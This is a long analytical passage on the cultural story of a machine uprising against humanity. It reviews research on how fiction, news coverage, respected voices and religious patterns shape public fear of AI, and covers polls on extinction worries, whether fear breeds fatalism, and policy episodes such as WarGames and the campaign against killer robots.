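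Repetition has a similar effect. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students on three occasions, two weeks apart, to rate how likely plausible statements were to be true. The ratings rose for repeated statements, whether they were true or false. The usual explanation is that people find a familiar statement easier to take in and mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Later experiments found the effect even for statements that people knew enough to reject.

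Most of these experiments used trivia, which people have little reason to think about carefully. Films also show machines revolting in an invented future rather than stating that they will revolt, so audiences repeatedly encounter the association between AI and revolt. People who don't believe in the uprising can strengthen that association just as well as people who do, for example by repeating the story when they greet a new robot with a joke about Skynet.

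### Exposure to robot fiction

Cultivation theory, which the communication researcher George Gerbner developed from the late 1960s, holds that years of watching television gradually make people see the real world as more like the one on the screen. Its classic evidence is that heavy viewers think violence is more common than light viewers do. A 1997 review by Michael Morgan and James Shanahan found that the relationship is weak, with an average correlation of about 0.09, so viewing accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in people's answers. The causation may also run the other way, since nervous people might stay in and watch more television.

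Sundar, Waddell and Jung (2016), in *The Hollywood robot syndrome*, surveyed 379 older adults with an average age of 66 and found that those who recalled more portrayals of robots were less anxious about robots. The theory seems to predict the opposite, that people who have seen more killer robots will be more afraid of real ones. Those who recalled robots that looked human or aroused sympathy also had more positive attitudes toward robots.

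This is weaker evidence for the benefits of robot films than it looks. According to Penn State, the researchers asked people to list up to three films with a robot in them, and 160 people remembered one, 129 two and 90 three. Those figures account for the whole sample, so it included nobody who remembered none. The survey also recorded the films people remembered, not all the films they had seen, and people who like robots may remember more of them. Someone can also be relaxed about a robot that fetches their pills and still expect a war with machines in fifty years. But the result counts against any simple claim that watching robots on screen makes people afraid of them.

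*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 1,222 people in the United States, conducted in the spring of 2020 with quotas for age, education and gender. When asked what AI can do, 228 people ticked "take over the world" and 624 ticked "replace human jobs". People who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe that AI could take over the world. They were more likely to believe that it could replace jobs or run surveillance, but so were people who got their information from the news.

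Whether people found the fiction realistic did seem to matter. About 35 percent called the AI in the *Terminator* films realistic, and 49 percent called it unrealistic. People who thought that entertainment in general depicts AI realistically had 1.3 times the odds of believing in a takeover, compared with people who thought the depictions unrealistic. The printed counts are 108 of 455 people (24 percent) in the first group and 33 of 175 (19 percent) in the second. The paper reports that the relationship is statistically significant, but a gap of five points between two groups of this size could easily be chance. The significant result may depend on how the test treated people who neither agreed nor disagreed.

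The same people had 2.8 times the odds of being optimistic about the future of AI. This may be because entertainment also has plenty of helpful robots, and people who trust films as a guide to AI may take those as seriously as the hostile ones. More respondents associated AI with helpful robots than with killer ones. It is also unclear whether watching films leads people to think a takeover is possible, or whether people who already think so find the films realistic.

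Nader and colleagues review earlier research in which viewers who were more absorbed in a story formed beliefs closer to it, especially when they had few other sources on the subject. For most of the last century, hardly anyone had met an AI system, so people had few sources besides fiction. But viewers don't always believe what they watch. In the focus groups that preceded the survey, only one participant called doomsday scenarios like the one in *The Terminator* realistic, and even this participant said the real thing would look nothing like the film. They expected a machine that was brilliant in one way and stupid in another to destroy the world by accident while trying to optimise some product.

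An experiment can separate cause from effect because the researchers decide who reads what. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, ran one with 815 people in the United States between January and May 2026. Most participants read neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems, in versions that did or did not describe the systems in human terms. Another 97 read excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks from AI, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Before and after reading, all participants answered questions, including one about whether people might become unable to turn off advanced AI.

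Describing the systems in human terms, such as saying that a machine "thinks", had little or no effect on readers' opinions, whereas explicit warnings of danger shifted them substantially in one sitting. People who read the warnings also began to use more human terms for AI themselves. The articles were non-fiction arguments, and participants answered the second set of questions straight after reading, so the experiment can't show what a film does or whether the change would last until the following week. Participants who had just read a set of warnings may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to see.

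### Fiction as evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who forecasts human extinction from AI, was complaining about the influence of films as early as 2007. In his essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he wrote that when he brought up advanced AI, people very often replied by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They reasoned from these stories as though they were historical cases showing how advanced AI tends to turn out, even though none of them thought the stories were true.

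A historical case is evidence because it happened. If three out of four countries that tried a policy went bankrupt, a fifth country considering it has reason to worry. A hundred films about robot revolts show only that screenwriters chose that plot, and they would have chosen it whether or not robots were likely to revolt. The films also include details that nobody has argued for, such as machines that hate us and a human resistance with a fair chance of winning.

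People who reject *The Terminator* as a prediction can still be influenced by it. Someone who insists that AI will be nothing like the film is still discussing AI in the film's terms. They may conclude that AI is safe because robots are clumsy and have no feelings, and never consider dangers that require neither.

Fiction can still be useful in an argument. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, point out that I. J. Good, who originated the idea of the intelligence explosion, advised people to take science fiction seriously. A story can draw attention to a possibility that nobody had considered, or describe a mechanism that readers can check. Williamson's humanoids, for instance, show how an order to guard people from harm could go wrong, and a reader can follow the reasoning without trusting Williamson. But the story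 doesn't show how often such orders would go wrong in practice.

### News coverage

News reports can link the story to real events. When researchers at Stanford University developed self-healing artificial skin, Fox News warned that robots could soon be wearing it and mentioned the cyborg assassin from the *Terminator* films, as dot.LA complained. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* quotes a headline about how humans could go extinct when "evil superhuman AI robots rise up like the Terminator".

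Examples like these are also vivid and easy to recall, so critics of the press may overestimate how common they are. Garvey and Maskal (2020) tested the charge that news coverage is biased against AI. They used Google's software to score the emotional tone of news from 1956 to 2018, and the evidence did not support the charge. They used the term "Terminator Syndrome" for the unchecked belief that public concern about AI is caused by negative coverage full of *Terminator* pictures. They worried that scientists who held this belief would stop talking to journalists and the public. If they are right, the idea that the press has made the public afraid of killer robots is itself something of a social truth.

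Other studies of the period before chatbots found a similar mixture. *From Skynet to Siri* (2018), a University of Delaware thesis, examined three major newspapers and a cable news network. The two most common ways of presenting AI were as Frankenstein's monster or runaway science, and as social progress. Most of the stories were positive. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) studied thirty years of the *New York Times* and found that worries about losing control of AI had grown, but so had hopes for its use in health care and education.

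Coverage of AI may have become more negative since ChatGPT was released in late 2022. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used two language models to identify the moral and the emotional tone of 8,924 English-language articles about AI, and compared them with 4,000 articles that appeared in the same searches but were mainly about something else. The articles were published between January 2022 and September 2024 by twelve news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American articles about AI were much more likely to convey caution, with morals about risk, greed, exploitation and bias.

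But North American news was more negative about other subjects too. There, the chance that an article was negative was 33 percent for articles about AI and 41 percent for the comparison articles. In the other regions, it was between 13 and 15 percent for AI articles and between 15 and 25 percent for comparison articles. This evidence suggests that North American journalists are more negative than their colleagues elsewhere, but less negative about AI than about their other subjects.

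Piper and Pearman also compared how often AI articles in different regions carried cautionary morals. The rate was 15.1 percentage points higher in North America, but only 5.0 points higher after they adjusted for negative tone. This adjustment is less convincing than the comparison with other articles. An article that warns about AI is negative partly because of the warning, so adjusting for tone removes some of the difference it is supposed to explain.

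Very little of the caution concerns anything like an uprising. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) categorized the AI risks in news from six regions. In North America, 50.9 percent of the coverage included societal risks, 32.9 percent included legal and rights-related risks, and only 6.7 percent included existential risks, of which a machine war is just one kind. Existential risks were most common in coverage from Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0 percent. Political leaning makes little difference to this. *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis of 7,840 articles, found that liberal-leaning American outlets were more averse to AI than conservative-leaning ones, mainly because they worried more that it would magnify social biases.

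These studies are good evidence that the press is not relentlessly hostile to AI, but weaker evidence about whether it helps sustain the uprising story. Programs that score the tone of text do not measure the effect of images, and Nieman Lab confirms that some articles carry stills from the *Terminator* films, although it also cites research that overall coverage is far from mostly negative. An average can also obscure a few very memorable articles. If readers forget nineteen reports about hospital software and remember the twentieth, about killer robots, balanced coverage could still leave them with a lopsided impression.

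### Respected voices

A claim becomes easier to believe when people with a reputation to lose repeat it. By the late 2010s, newspapers were reporting warnings about AI from the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. Geraci and Robinson cite such reports as part of the growing attention to apocalyptic ideas about AI. President Biden's remark that AI could "overtake human thinking" later became a headline.

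Nobody can check everything, so it is often sensible to rely on other people's judgement. This works best when those people know the subject and have reached their views independently. Hawking was an expert on black holes, which only modestly qualified him to predict what machines will do. And if ten famous people all got their views from the same book, their agreement is little more evidence than the opinion of one of them.

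Warnings about AI are often understood by the public as predictions of war, even when they describe something else. Hawking warned that AI may replace humans altogether, and Musk that it could become an immortal dictator, but neither outcome is a war. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and it did not mention robots or an uprising. A reader who learns that leading scientists fear extinction, and who knows only one story about how machines could cause it, can easily conclude that the scientists expect that story to come true.

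*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) provides some evidence of what prominent people argue. It used several language models to extract the reasoning of guests in episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast released between 2018 and 2026. The podcast features long interviews, and its guests include many well-known AI researchers and executives. The paper found 106 pessimistic conclusions and 87 optimistic ones about existential risk, and grouped the arguments on each side by the mechanism they relied on.

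Four arguments, by four speakers, were about hostile machines attacking their creators, like Skynet or Frankenstein's monster. Fourteen, by twelve speakers, were about a superintelligence whose goals have no place for humans, and many others were about machines improving faster than people could control them. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and some have no background in AI. Still, the uprising story seems to be a minority view even among the pessimists on a very popular programme.

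### The religious pattern

Some writers think the story also succeeds because it has a familiar structure. Geraci finds parallels between digital immortality and the ancient apocalypses, and Geraci and Robinson point out that these extend even to the order of events. In the Christian version, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before its final destruction, while in the digital one, technology creates a paradise on Earth before biological life ends.

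People whose culture has told this story for two thousand years may find a new version easy to accept, even if they have no religious beliefs. Geraci also traces how the idea spread, from Moravec's first publication on uploading, in the science fiction magazine *Analog* in 1978, to *Rolling Stone*'s coverage of Kurzweil by 2009. In a survey by Geraci, 30 percent of robotics enthusiasts had read at least one book of this kind. Novelists such as Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow portrayed uploading as a source of crime and exploitation, but Geraci thinks they still helped make it familiar.

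Geraci treats the special report that included Brooks's article in the same way. Its editors meant to make the singularity less credible, and most of its contributors doubted or rejected the idea. But the magazine went to more than 385,000 professionals, and Geraci takes the mere decision to publish such a report as a sign that engineers considered the singularity worth debating. The report may have made the idea more respectable.

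But the theory has a large gap as an explanation of technodamnation. Geraci describes a story of salvation in which the enemy is the human body and machines rescue people from it, whereas in technodamnation the machines are the enemy. It would not be hard to extend the pattern, since the ancient apocalypses include a final battle between good and evil, but Geraci's evidence is mainly about people who look forward to the singularity. In the symposium that Geraci and Robinson introduce, the anthropologist Beth Singler comes closer to explaining both outlooks by arguing that anxiety lies at the root of the hope as well as the despair.

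Many political movements also promise that a corrupt world will soon give way to a pure one, so a resemblance to religious apocalypse does not prove that the story descends from it. Geraci contrasts this with Japan, where Buddhist and Shinto ideas gave robots a place in religious life without any apocalypse, and priests performed rituals for new factory robots. But the Japanese seem no fonder of robots than Americans are, so a different religious background does not seem to remove the unease. In the same symposium, Syed Mustafa Ali criticises Geraci for leaving out the history and politics of race and colonialism, which might help to explain why some societies so readily fear being overthrown. *R.U.R.* resembles a story of rebellious slaves at least as closely as it resembles the Book of Revelation.

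### Whether a fear that films taught is unfounded

Critics often go further and argue that the fear of AI has no basis because it comes from films. Koçak and colleagues found two podcast guests who reasoned this way. In their summary, the guests' argument is that a century of fiction about robot takeovers has taught people to see a takeover as a logical progression, and that people also treat robots as if they were human and overestimate their intelligence. On this view, public fear is a product of culture rather than a rational assessment of the risks. Koçak and colleagues do not judge whether the argument is sound.

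The first step is plausible, but the evidence on exposure is weak and mixed. Even if it is true, "unfounded" can mean that a person has no good reason for a belief or that the belief is false, and the argument supports only the first of these. Somebody whose sole reason for expecting a machine war is *The Terminator* has no good reason to expect one, but one could still happen, and other people may have better reasons to expect it. Plenty of people first learned from a disaster film that an asteroid could hit the Earth. The film probably got most of the science wrong, but astronomers know from craters and telescopes that asteroids do hit the Earth. Philosophers call the mistake of judging a belief false because of where it came from the genetic fallacy.

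The origin of a belief matters when people offer the belief as evidence. Suppose that, because of films, 40 percent of people would expect a machine war whether or not one were likely. Their expectation is then not evidence either way. A person who had put the chance at 5 percent for other reasons should leave it there, however many of their neighbours are worried. The critics are right that the neighbours' worry should not raise the estimate, but it should not lower it either.

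The argument works equally well against optimists. In the survey by Nader and colleagues, people who found fictional AI realistic were more optimistic about AI, so if coming from films discredits fear, it discredits a good deal of hope as well. Another podcast guest attributed talk of existential risk to the status anxiety of clever men who dislike the prospect of a cleverer machine. Six pessimistic guests blamed complacency and denial for the failure to take the danger seriously. Any of these explanations might be accurate as psychology, but neither side learns anything about machines from them.

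Koçak and colleagues also identified the basic disagreements between optimists and pessimists about existential risk. About two-thirds were over forecasts or over what causes what, and only about a ninth were over values. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy disagreed about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and knowing whether films had influenced them would not help answer that question.

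## Whether the story makes people pessimistic

Someone who is pessimistic about AI may judge a bad outcome likely, feel anxious about it, or believe that nobody can prevent it. A person can easily have one of these attitudes without the others. An actuary might put the chance of a machine war at one in five and not feel anxious about it. A child who has just seen *The Terminator* might be frightened without having any idea how likely such a war is. Plenty of people think they have no say in what technology companies build, yet expect the results to be fairly good.

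A gloomy forecast may be correct, so it is not a failing in itself. Anxiety can be out of proportion to a danger, but it can't be true or false. Fatalism, the belief that nobody can prevent a disaster, probably matters most in practice, because a fatalist has no reason to try. If enough people are fatalists, a preventable disaster may happen only because they didn't try to stop it.

The British survey that Cave, Coughlan and Dihal published in 2019 touched on all three. It presented four hopes and four fears, and more people were excited than concerned about only two of them, an easier life and a longer one. Respondents generally felt that they had no control over how AI developed. Some attributed this to the power of companies and governments, and others thought that technology advances whatever anyone wants. Only the second group were fatalists about technology, since a person who blames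 companies may think that a different government could restrain them.

### How many people expect a disaster

Pollsters rarely ask about a war with machines. They ask about extinction instead, and the answers depend heavily on the wording. In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 adult US citizens which events were "most likely to cause human extinction" and let them choose up to three (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Nuclear war came first with 55 percent. "Robots / artificial intelligence" came fifth with 16 percent, just ahead of a religious apocalypse (12 percent) and the bees dying out (11 percent).

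Questions about AI alone get higher numbers. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered American voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026, and 27 percent said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). According to the technology site Android Central (2025), a Yahoo and YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults in October 2025 showed that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. But 61 percent in the same poll thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence". If both figures are right, at least a tenth of the sample agreed with both statements. Both could be true, since a machine less intelligent than humans could still destroy us, but it's more likely that people called several futures likely without comparing them.

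Opinion did not swing from 16 percent to a majority and back within a year, so none of these figures alone gives the share of Americans who expect a catastrophe. Changes in the answers to a single question are more informative. YouGov (2025) reported that concern about AI ending the human race had risen since March 2025. YouGov's *AI* (2026), a poll of 1,099 American adult citizens from March 31 to April 2, 2026, asked how concerned people were that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Eighteen percent were very concerned, 27 percent were somewhat concerned, 38 percent were not very or not at all concerned, and the rest weren't sure.

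### Concern and fear

"Concerned" is an awkward word for measuring pessimism. People who are concerned about extinction may think it likely, or may think it very unlikely but still fear it.

The best-known question about AI has this problem too, because it asks about daily life, and people could easily answer it while thinking of their children's homework rather than a war with machines. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults between June 22 and 28, 2026, how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. Fifty-two percent were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent were equally both. The figures had changed little from a year earlier, when they were 50, 10 and 38 percent.

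YouGov separated the feelings better by letting people choose as many as applied from a list. Fifty-four percent of Americans chose "cautious" and 47 percent "concerned", but only 23 percent chose "scared", the same share that chose "hopeful". In the same poll, 46 percent expected AI to affect society negatively, while 28 percent expected it to affect their own lives negatively.

### Commoner worries

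Extinction is also well down the list of things about AI that concern people. The table gives the shares in YouGov's spring 2026 poll.

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading video and audio deepfakes | 63% | 18% | 81% |
| Erosion of personal privacy | 54% | 27% | 81% |
| Decline of human oversight in decisions | 57% | 23% | 80% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 45% | 31% | 76% |
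| Creation of harmful weapons | 44% | 28% | 72% |
| End of the human race | 18% | 27% | 45% |

Most people were concerned about harmful weapons and the loss of human oversight, the items closest to technodamnation, though neither requires a hostile machine. When the poll asked whom people trusted more to decide about deadly force, 53 percent said American military leaders and 3 percent said the military's AI systems. This suggests that people strongly dislike armed machines that decide for themselves, whether or not they expect the machines to rebel.

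The order is similar when people are asked about technology in general. In another 2026 survey by YouGov, 84 percent of Americans were concerned about misinformation, 83 percent about privacy, and 41 percent that some technology would end the human race. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 American adults in June and July 2026. Sixty-nine percent expected AI to harm privacy and data security over the next ten years, 61 percent expected it to harm children's safety online, and 58 percent expected it to harm jobs. The survey had no question about machines taking over.

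Young adults seem to be the most worried about jobs. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) links their growing wariness to the fear that AI will take jobs. Much of the remaining distrust is of people. Gallup (2026) found that only 27 percent of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent the year before.

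Deepfakes are already common, so people can worry about them without predicting the future. Greater concern about deepfakes therefore doesn't show that people think extinction matters less. But robot films don't easily explain Americans' pessimism, because the worries that films dramatise most are less common than worries about privacy, which popular films are rarely about.

### Differences between countries

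In early 2025 Pew also asked its question about excitement and concern in 25 countries. About half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited, compared with only 16 percent in South Korea, a gap far too large to be due to sampling error.

The comparison of 25 countries shows that pessimism about AI is not universal, but it is poor evidence about the causes. Growing up with *The Terminator* does not easily explain Americans' concern, because South Koreans have seen the film too and are less concerned. Concern is also high in Greece and Brazil, which are not known for producing robot films. Countries also differ in how secure people's jobs are, how much they trust their governments, and how much they have benefited from new technology in living memory. With at least as many differences as countries, a researcher could find support for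 almost any cultural theory. "Concerned" may also be a stronger word in some languages than in others.

Comparisons are even less reliable when the questions differ. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes Europeans as more optimistic than Americans about AI at work. Its evidence is that over 60 percent of Europeans view AI at work positively, while 71 percent of Americans in a different poll feared that AI would permanently put too many people out of work. A person could easily hold both views. The paper also notes that labour protections are generally stronger in the European countries, which would be a reason for calm unrelated to stories.

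Comparing people within one country avoids some of these problems. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports a survey of 1,099 American adults in mid-2023. People who agreed more strongly that reality matches science fiction perceived slightly more risk from AI, but they also trusted it more and felt more positive about it, and this second link was stronger. Nader's group had found much the same combination in 2020, so if the films make people pessimistic about AI, they apparently make the same people enthusiastic about it too.

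### Whether extinction crowds out other worries

Some critics object to talk of extinction because they think it draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that stories about superintelligence may distract from pressing issues. One added that a story can be easy to talk about without describing the greatest risk.

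Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether fear of extinction makes people worry less about biased software and fake videos, as it would if people had only a fixed amount of worry. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. The third, in June, had 4,800 in the United States.

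One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how much they would matter. Only the third experiment asked for all three ratings.

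The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These increases are about 6 or 7 percent of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant after adjusting for the number of tests.

Worry about immediate harms did not consistently fall. The rating of AI's capability to cause them rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a statistically doubtful 0.12 in the third. The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, though this narrowly missed significance after adjustment. In the third experiment, which was larger and partly a check on the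 first two, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily be chance. Even after reading about extinction, participants considered immediate harms much more likely than existential ones.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make readers stop caring about bias or fake videos. It doesn't settle the whole dispute, because newspapers have limited space and parliamentary committees have limited time. Talk of extinction could crowd out other subjects there even if readers still care about them.

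The participants also came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, compared 1,510 Americans from Prolific with 1,099 from a more representative sample in late 2024. The Prolific group perceived less risk from AI, and 57 percent of them supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66 percent of the others. This difference more obviously affects the average level of worry than the effect of a headline, since calmer participants might react in the same way. But the participants knew more about AI than most people, so the headlines might have a larger effect on a less familiar audience.

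### The case that it breeds fatalism

A story in which machines inevitably turn on their makers could persuade people that there is no point in trying to stop them. The message of the second *Terminator* film is that people make their own fate, but in the third, the heroes learn that they had only postponed the war. Someone persuaded by the third film would stop lobbying politicians to prevent such a war and start preparing to survive it.

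Trippenbach and colleagues give a more general reason to expect resignation, or something like it. Psychological research suggests that people avoid or dismiss reminders of death. People may also find a takeover too remote from their own lives to engage with. In October 2025, the researchers tested 18 messages they had written on six themes to see which would make 1,063 Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst.

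The researchers accept that the risk of extinction is real and want the public to demand regulation, so they had no obvious motive to find that the warning fails. But a forced ranking only shows that other messages worked better. A warning could persuade everyone who reads it and still rank last. The test also didn't require anyone to sign or write anything.

Fear of death also explains the results rather poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about extinction, and people in the focus groups kept bringing up teenagers who had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Death does not seem to put people off when they can picture it happening to someone they know. The remoteness of a takeover explains the pattern better, and indifference to a remote danger isn't fatalism. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that films add to this remoteness, because killer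 robots and charismatic heroes make a takeover seem as fictional as superhero villains. If so, the uprising story leads people to dismiss the danger rather than give up in the face of it.

The Argument's poll looks like better evidence for fatalism. Only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Of all voters, 27 percent thought extinction likely, and a quarter thought so but did not name AI. So about one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely named AI, compared with about one in eighteen of the other voters. Rounding makes these fractions rough, but thinking extinction likely seems to have had very little effect on what people wanted from politicians.

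This doesn't show that those voters "don't care", as the headline says. Some may have despaired. Others may have said "likely" without meaning much by it, or been more worried about immediate problems such as paying the rent. Lakshya Jain, who runs the magazine's polling, thinks the danger remains theoretical to people until they see its effects in their own lives.

### The case that it moves people to act

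The opposite view is that people who see a danger coming will demand protection from it. Polls fit this reasonably well. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 75 percent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, and in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 68 percent thought the government had done too little. People who had given up would have little reason to ask for rules. But most respondents could have been thinking of privacy or jobs rather than a war with machines.

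The 2023 survey by Pauketat and colleagues is more relevant. They built an index of existential risk from three statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, that humanity will be able to control powerful AI (scored in reverse), and that AI safety is among the world's most important issues. People who scored higher were also more likely to support global bans on sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and human-robot hybrids. Doubting that humanity can control powerful AI is fairly close to fatalism, yet the index that includes this doubt was associated with support for action. The third statement makes this result harder to interpret, since anyone who considers AI safety a top issue will naturally favour action. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used the same survey to study support for slowing AI development and banning some kinds of it, and Pauketat (2026), in *2025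 End of Year Summary*, reports that perceived risk and trust both predicted people's views on such policies. None of this shows whether people's beliefs about risk or their policy views came first. People who dislike AI for other reasons may both want bans and be more willing to believe it will kill us.

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked 89 people the same questions before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard in March 2026. The event was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. Afterwards, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was 70 percent. Among people who had known little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. Among self-described experts, nobody raised their estimates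 and 20 percent lowered them.

Ninety-six percent said afterwards that reducing the risk should be a global priority. So people can hold a very gloomy forecast and still believe that action is worthwhile, at least right after a lecture. But the audience had chosen to spend an evening on extinction, one of the researchers had a book to defend, and agreeing that something should be a priority requires no action.

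Research on other dangers suggests that the effect depends on what people can do about the danger. A 2015 review of 127 papers by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages had a modest positive effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and worked better when they also told people how to protect themselves. Most of those messages concerned dangers that a person can reduce alone, such as smoking, so climate change is a closer comparison to AI. In a 2024 study of some 59,000 people in 63 countries, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues found that gloomy messages made people more willing to share information on social media but less willing to do a tedious task that paid for planting trees. Fear of AI might similarly lead many people to post about it but very few to write to politicians.

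Political opinion can also change without people becoming more pessimistic about AI. Between early spring and summer 2026, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49 to 61 percent in Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys, which mostly interviewed the same people twice. The share expecting AI to be bad for the country went from 42 to 39 percent, a drop that could be chance, so the increased opposition seems to have come more from concern about local building than from fear of an AI catastrophe.

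This evidence gives very little support to the claim that frightening stories about AI make people fatalistic, mainly because hardly anyone has measured fatalism. There is a little more evidence that the stories move people to act, but it is largely about opinions rather than actions. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants about signing a petition for responsible AI, and the second experiment covered support for AI policies, but their article gives no results for either.

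### The war story by itself

No study appears to separate the effect of the war story from that of other fears about AI. The experiments used warnings about extinction or loss of control, which readers could picture as a robot army, an engineered disease or nothing in particular, so the results may not apply to the war story. A war has a recognizable enemy, which could make it more frightening than an indifferent machine. Humans might also win a war, so the story could make people less fatalistic than Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast of certain defeat does. But it might also encourage them to wait for the fighting to start before acting.

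The nearest precedent is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. Trippenbach and colleagues count it among the films that raised public concern and mobilised people. They think it worked because viewers knew about Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. No one has lived through a war with machines, so *The Day After* is only limited evidence that a film about one would have the same effect.

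A fairly cheap experiment could test this. Researchers could give some people a story about a machine war and others a story in which an indifferent machine kills just as many people. A month later, they could ask both groups how likely they think such a disaster is, how they feel about it, and whether anyone could prevent it. They should also give participants a real chance to write to a politician and count the letters each group sends.

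## The story in military and AI policy

A film can affect policy without changing public opinion if the right person watches it. President Ronald Reagan saw *WarGames* at Camp David on June 4, 1983, according to TWZ's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*. In the film, a teenager with a home computer breaks into the system that controls America's nuclear missiles. He starts what he thinks is a game, and the military computer nearly turns it into a real war.

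### Reagan's question

A few days later, Reagan described the plot at a White House meeting and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could really happen. A week later, Vessey answered that "the problem is much worse than you think," Kaplan (2016) reports in the New York Times. Fifteen months of memos and studies followed, and in September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on computer security. It put the National Security Agency in charge of securing the government's computer systems, according to *Nervous System*, an article from the consulting firm BRG.

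The directive exists and the timing fits, but the link to the film depends mostly on Kaplan. TWZ, FindLaw and New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* retell the story from his work, so they add little independent support. A 1984 House committee report on the first federal computer crime law provides some separate evidence, as it described the film's depiction of a home computer dialling into other machines as realistic.

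According to FindLaw, a small group of scientists had worried about computer break-ins since the first days of the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet, and American intelligence was already exploiting similar security holes in Russia and China. One of those scientists, Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, had advised the film's writers. The film therefore brought Reagan a warning that experts had been giving for years without getting his attention. It probably made the government act sooner, though nobody can say by how much. Congress reversed part of the result in 1987, when it gave a civilian agency responsibility for securing most civilian government computers.

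The directive was about people breaking into computers. It did not address the machine in *WarGames* that controls missiles and misunderstands what it is doing. So although a film about AI influenced policy, this is a poor example of the uprising story doing so.

### Selva's "Terminator conundrum"

In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, used the phrase "Terminator conundrum" for the question of what happens when a machine that can kill can also decide for itself. That October, Matthew Rosenberg and John Markoff used the phrase in the headline of a New York Times report on a Pentagon debate over how much independence to give such weapons. Rivals might build fully autonomous weapons whether or not America did.

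The phrase does not appear to have changed any rule. The Pentagon's November 2012 directive on autonomous weapons already required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the 2023 revision kept that wording. Selva himself told senators in 2017 that it would not be reasonable to put robots in charge of whether to take a human life.

Selva also used the film's name for a question about weapons that attack the enemy as intended, but with no person approving each shot. In the film, Skynet turns on the people who built it. The weapons Selva was asking about could be a terrible idea even if they always followed orders.

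### The campaign against killer robots

Campaigners against these weapons had already chosen a more dramatic name. Human Rights Watch published a report subtitled "The Case against Killer Robots" in 2012, and a coalition of organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots the following April. They wanted a treaty banning weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Governments began discussing the subject at the United Nations in 2014 but had not agreed on a treaty by the end of 2025.

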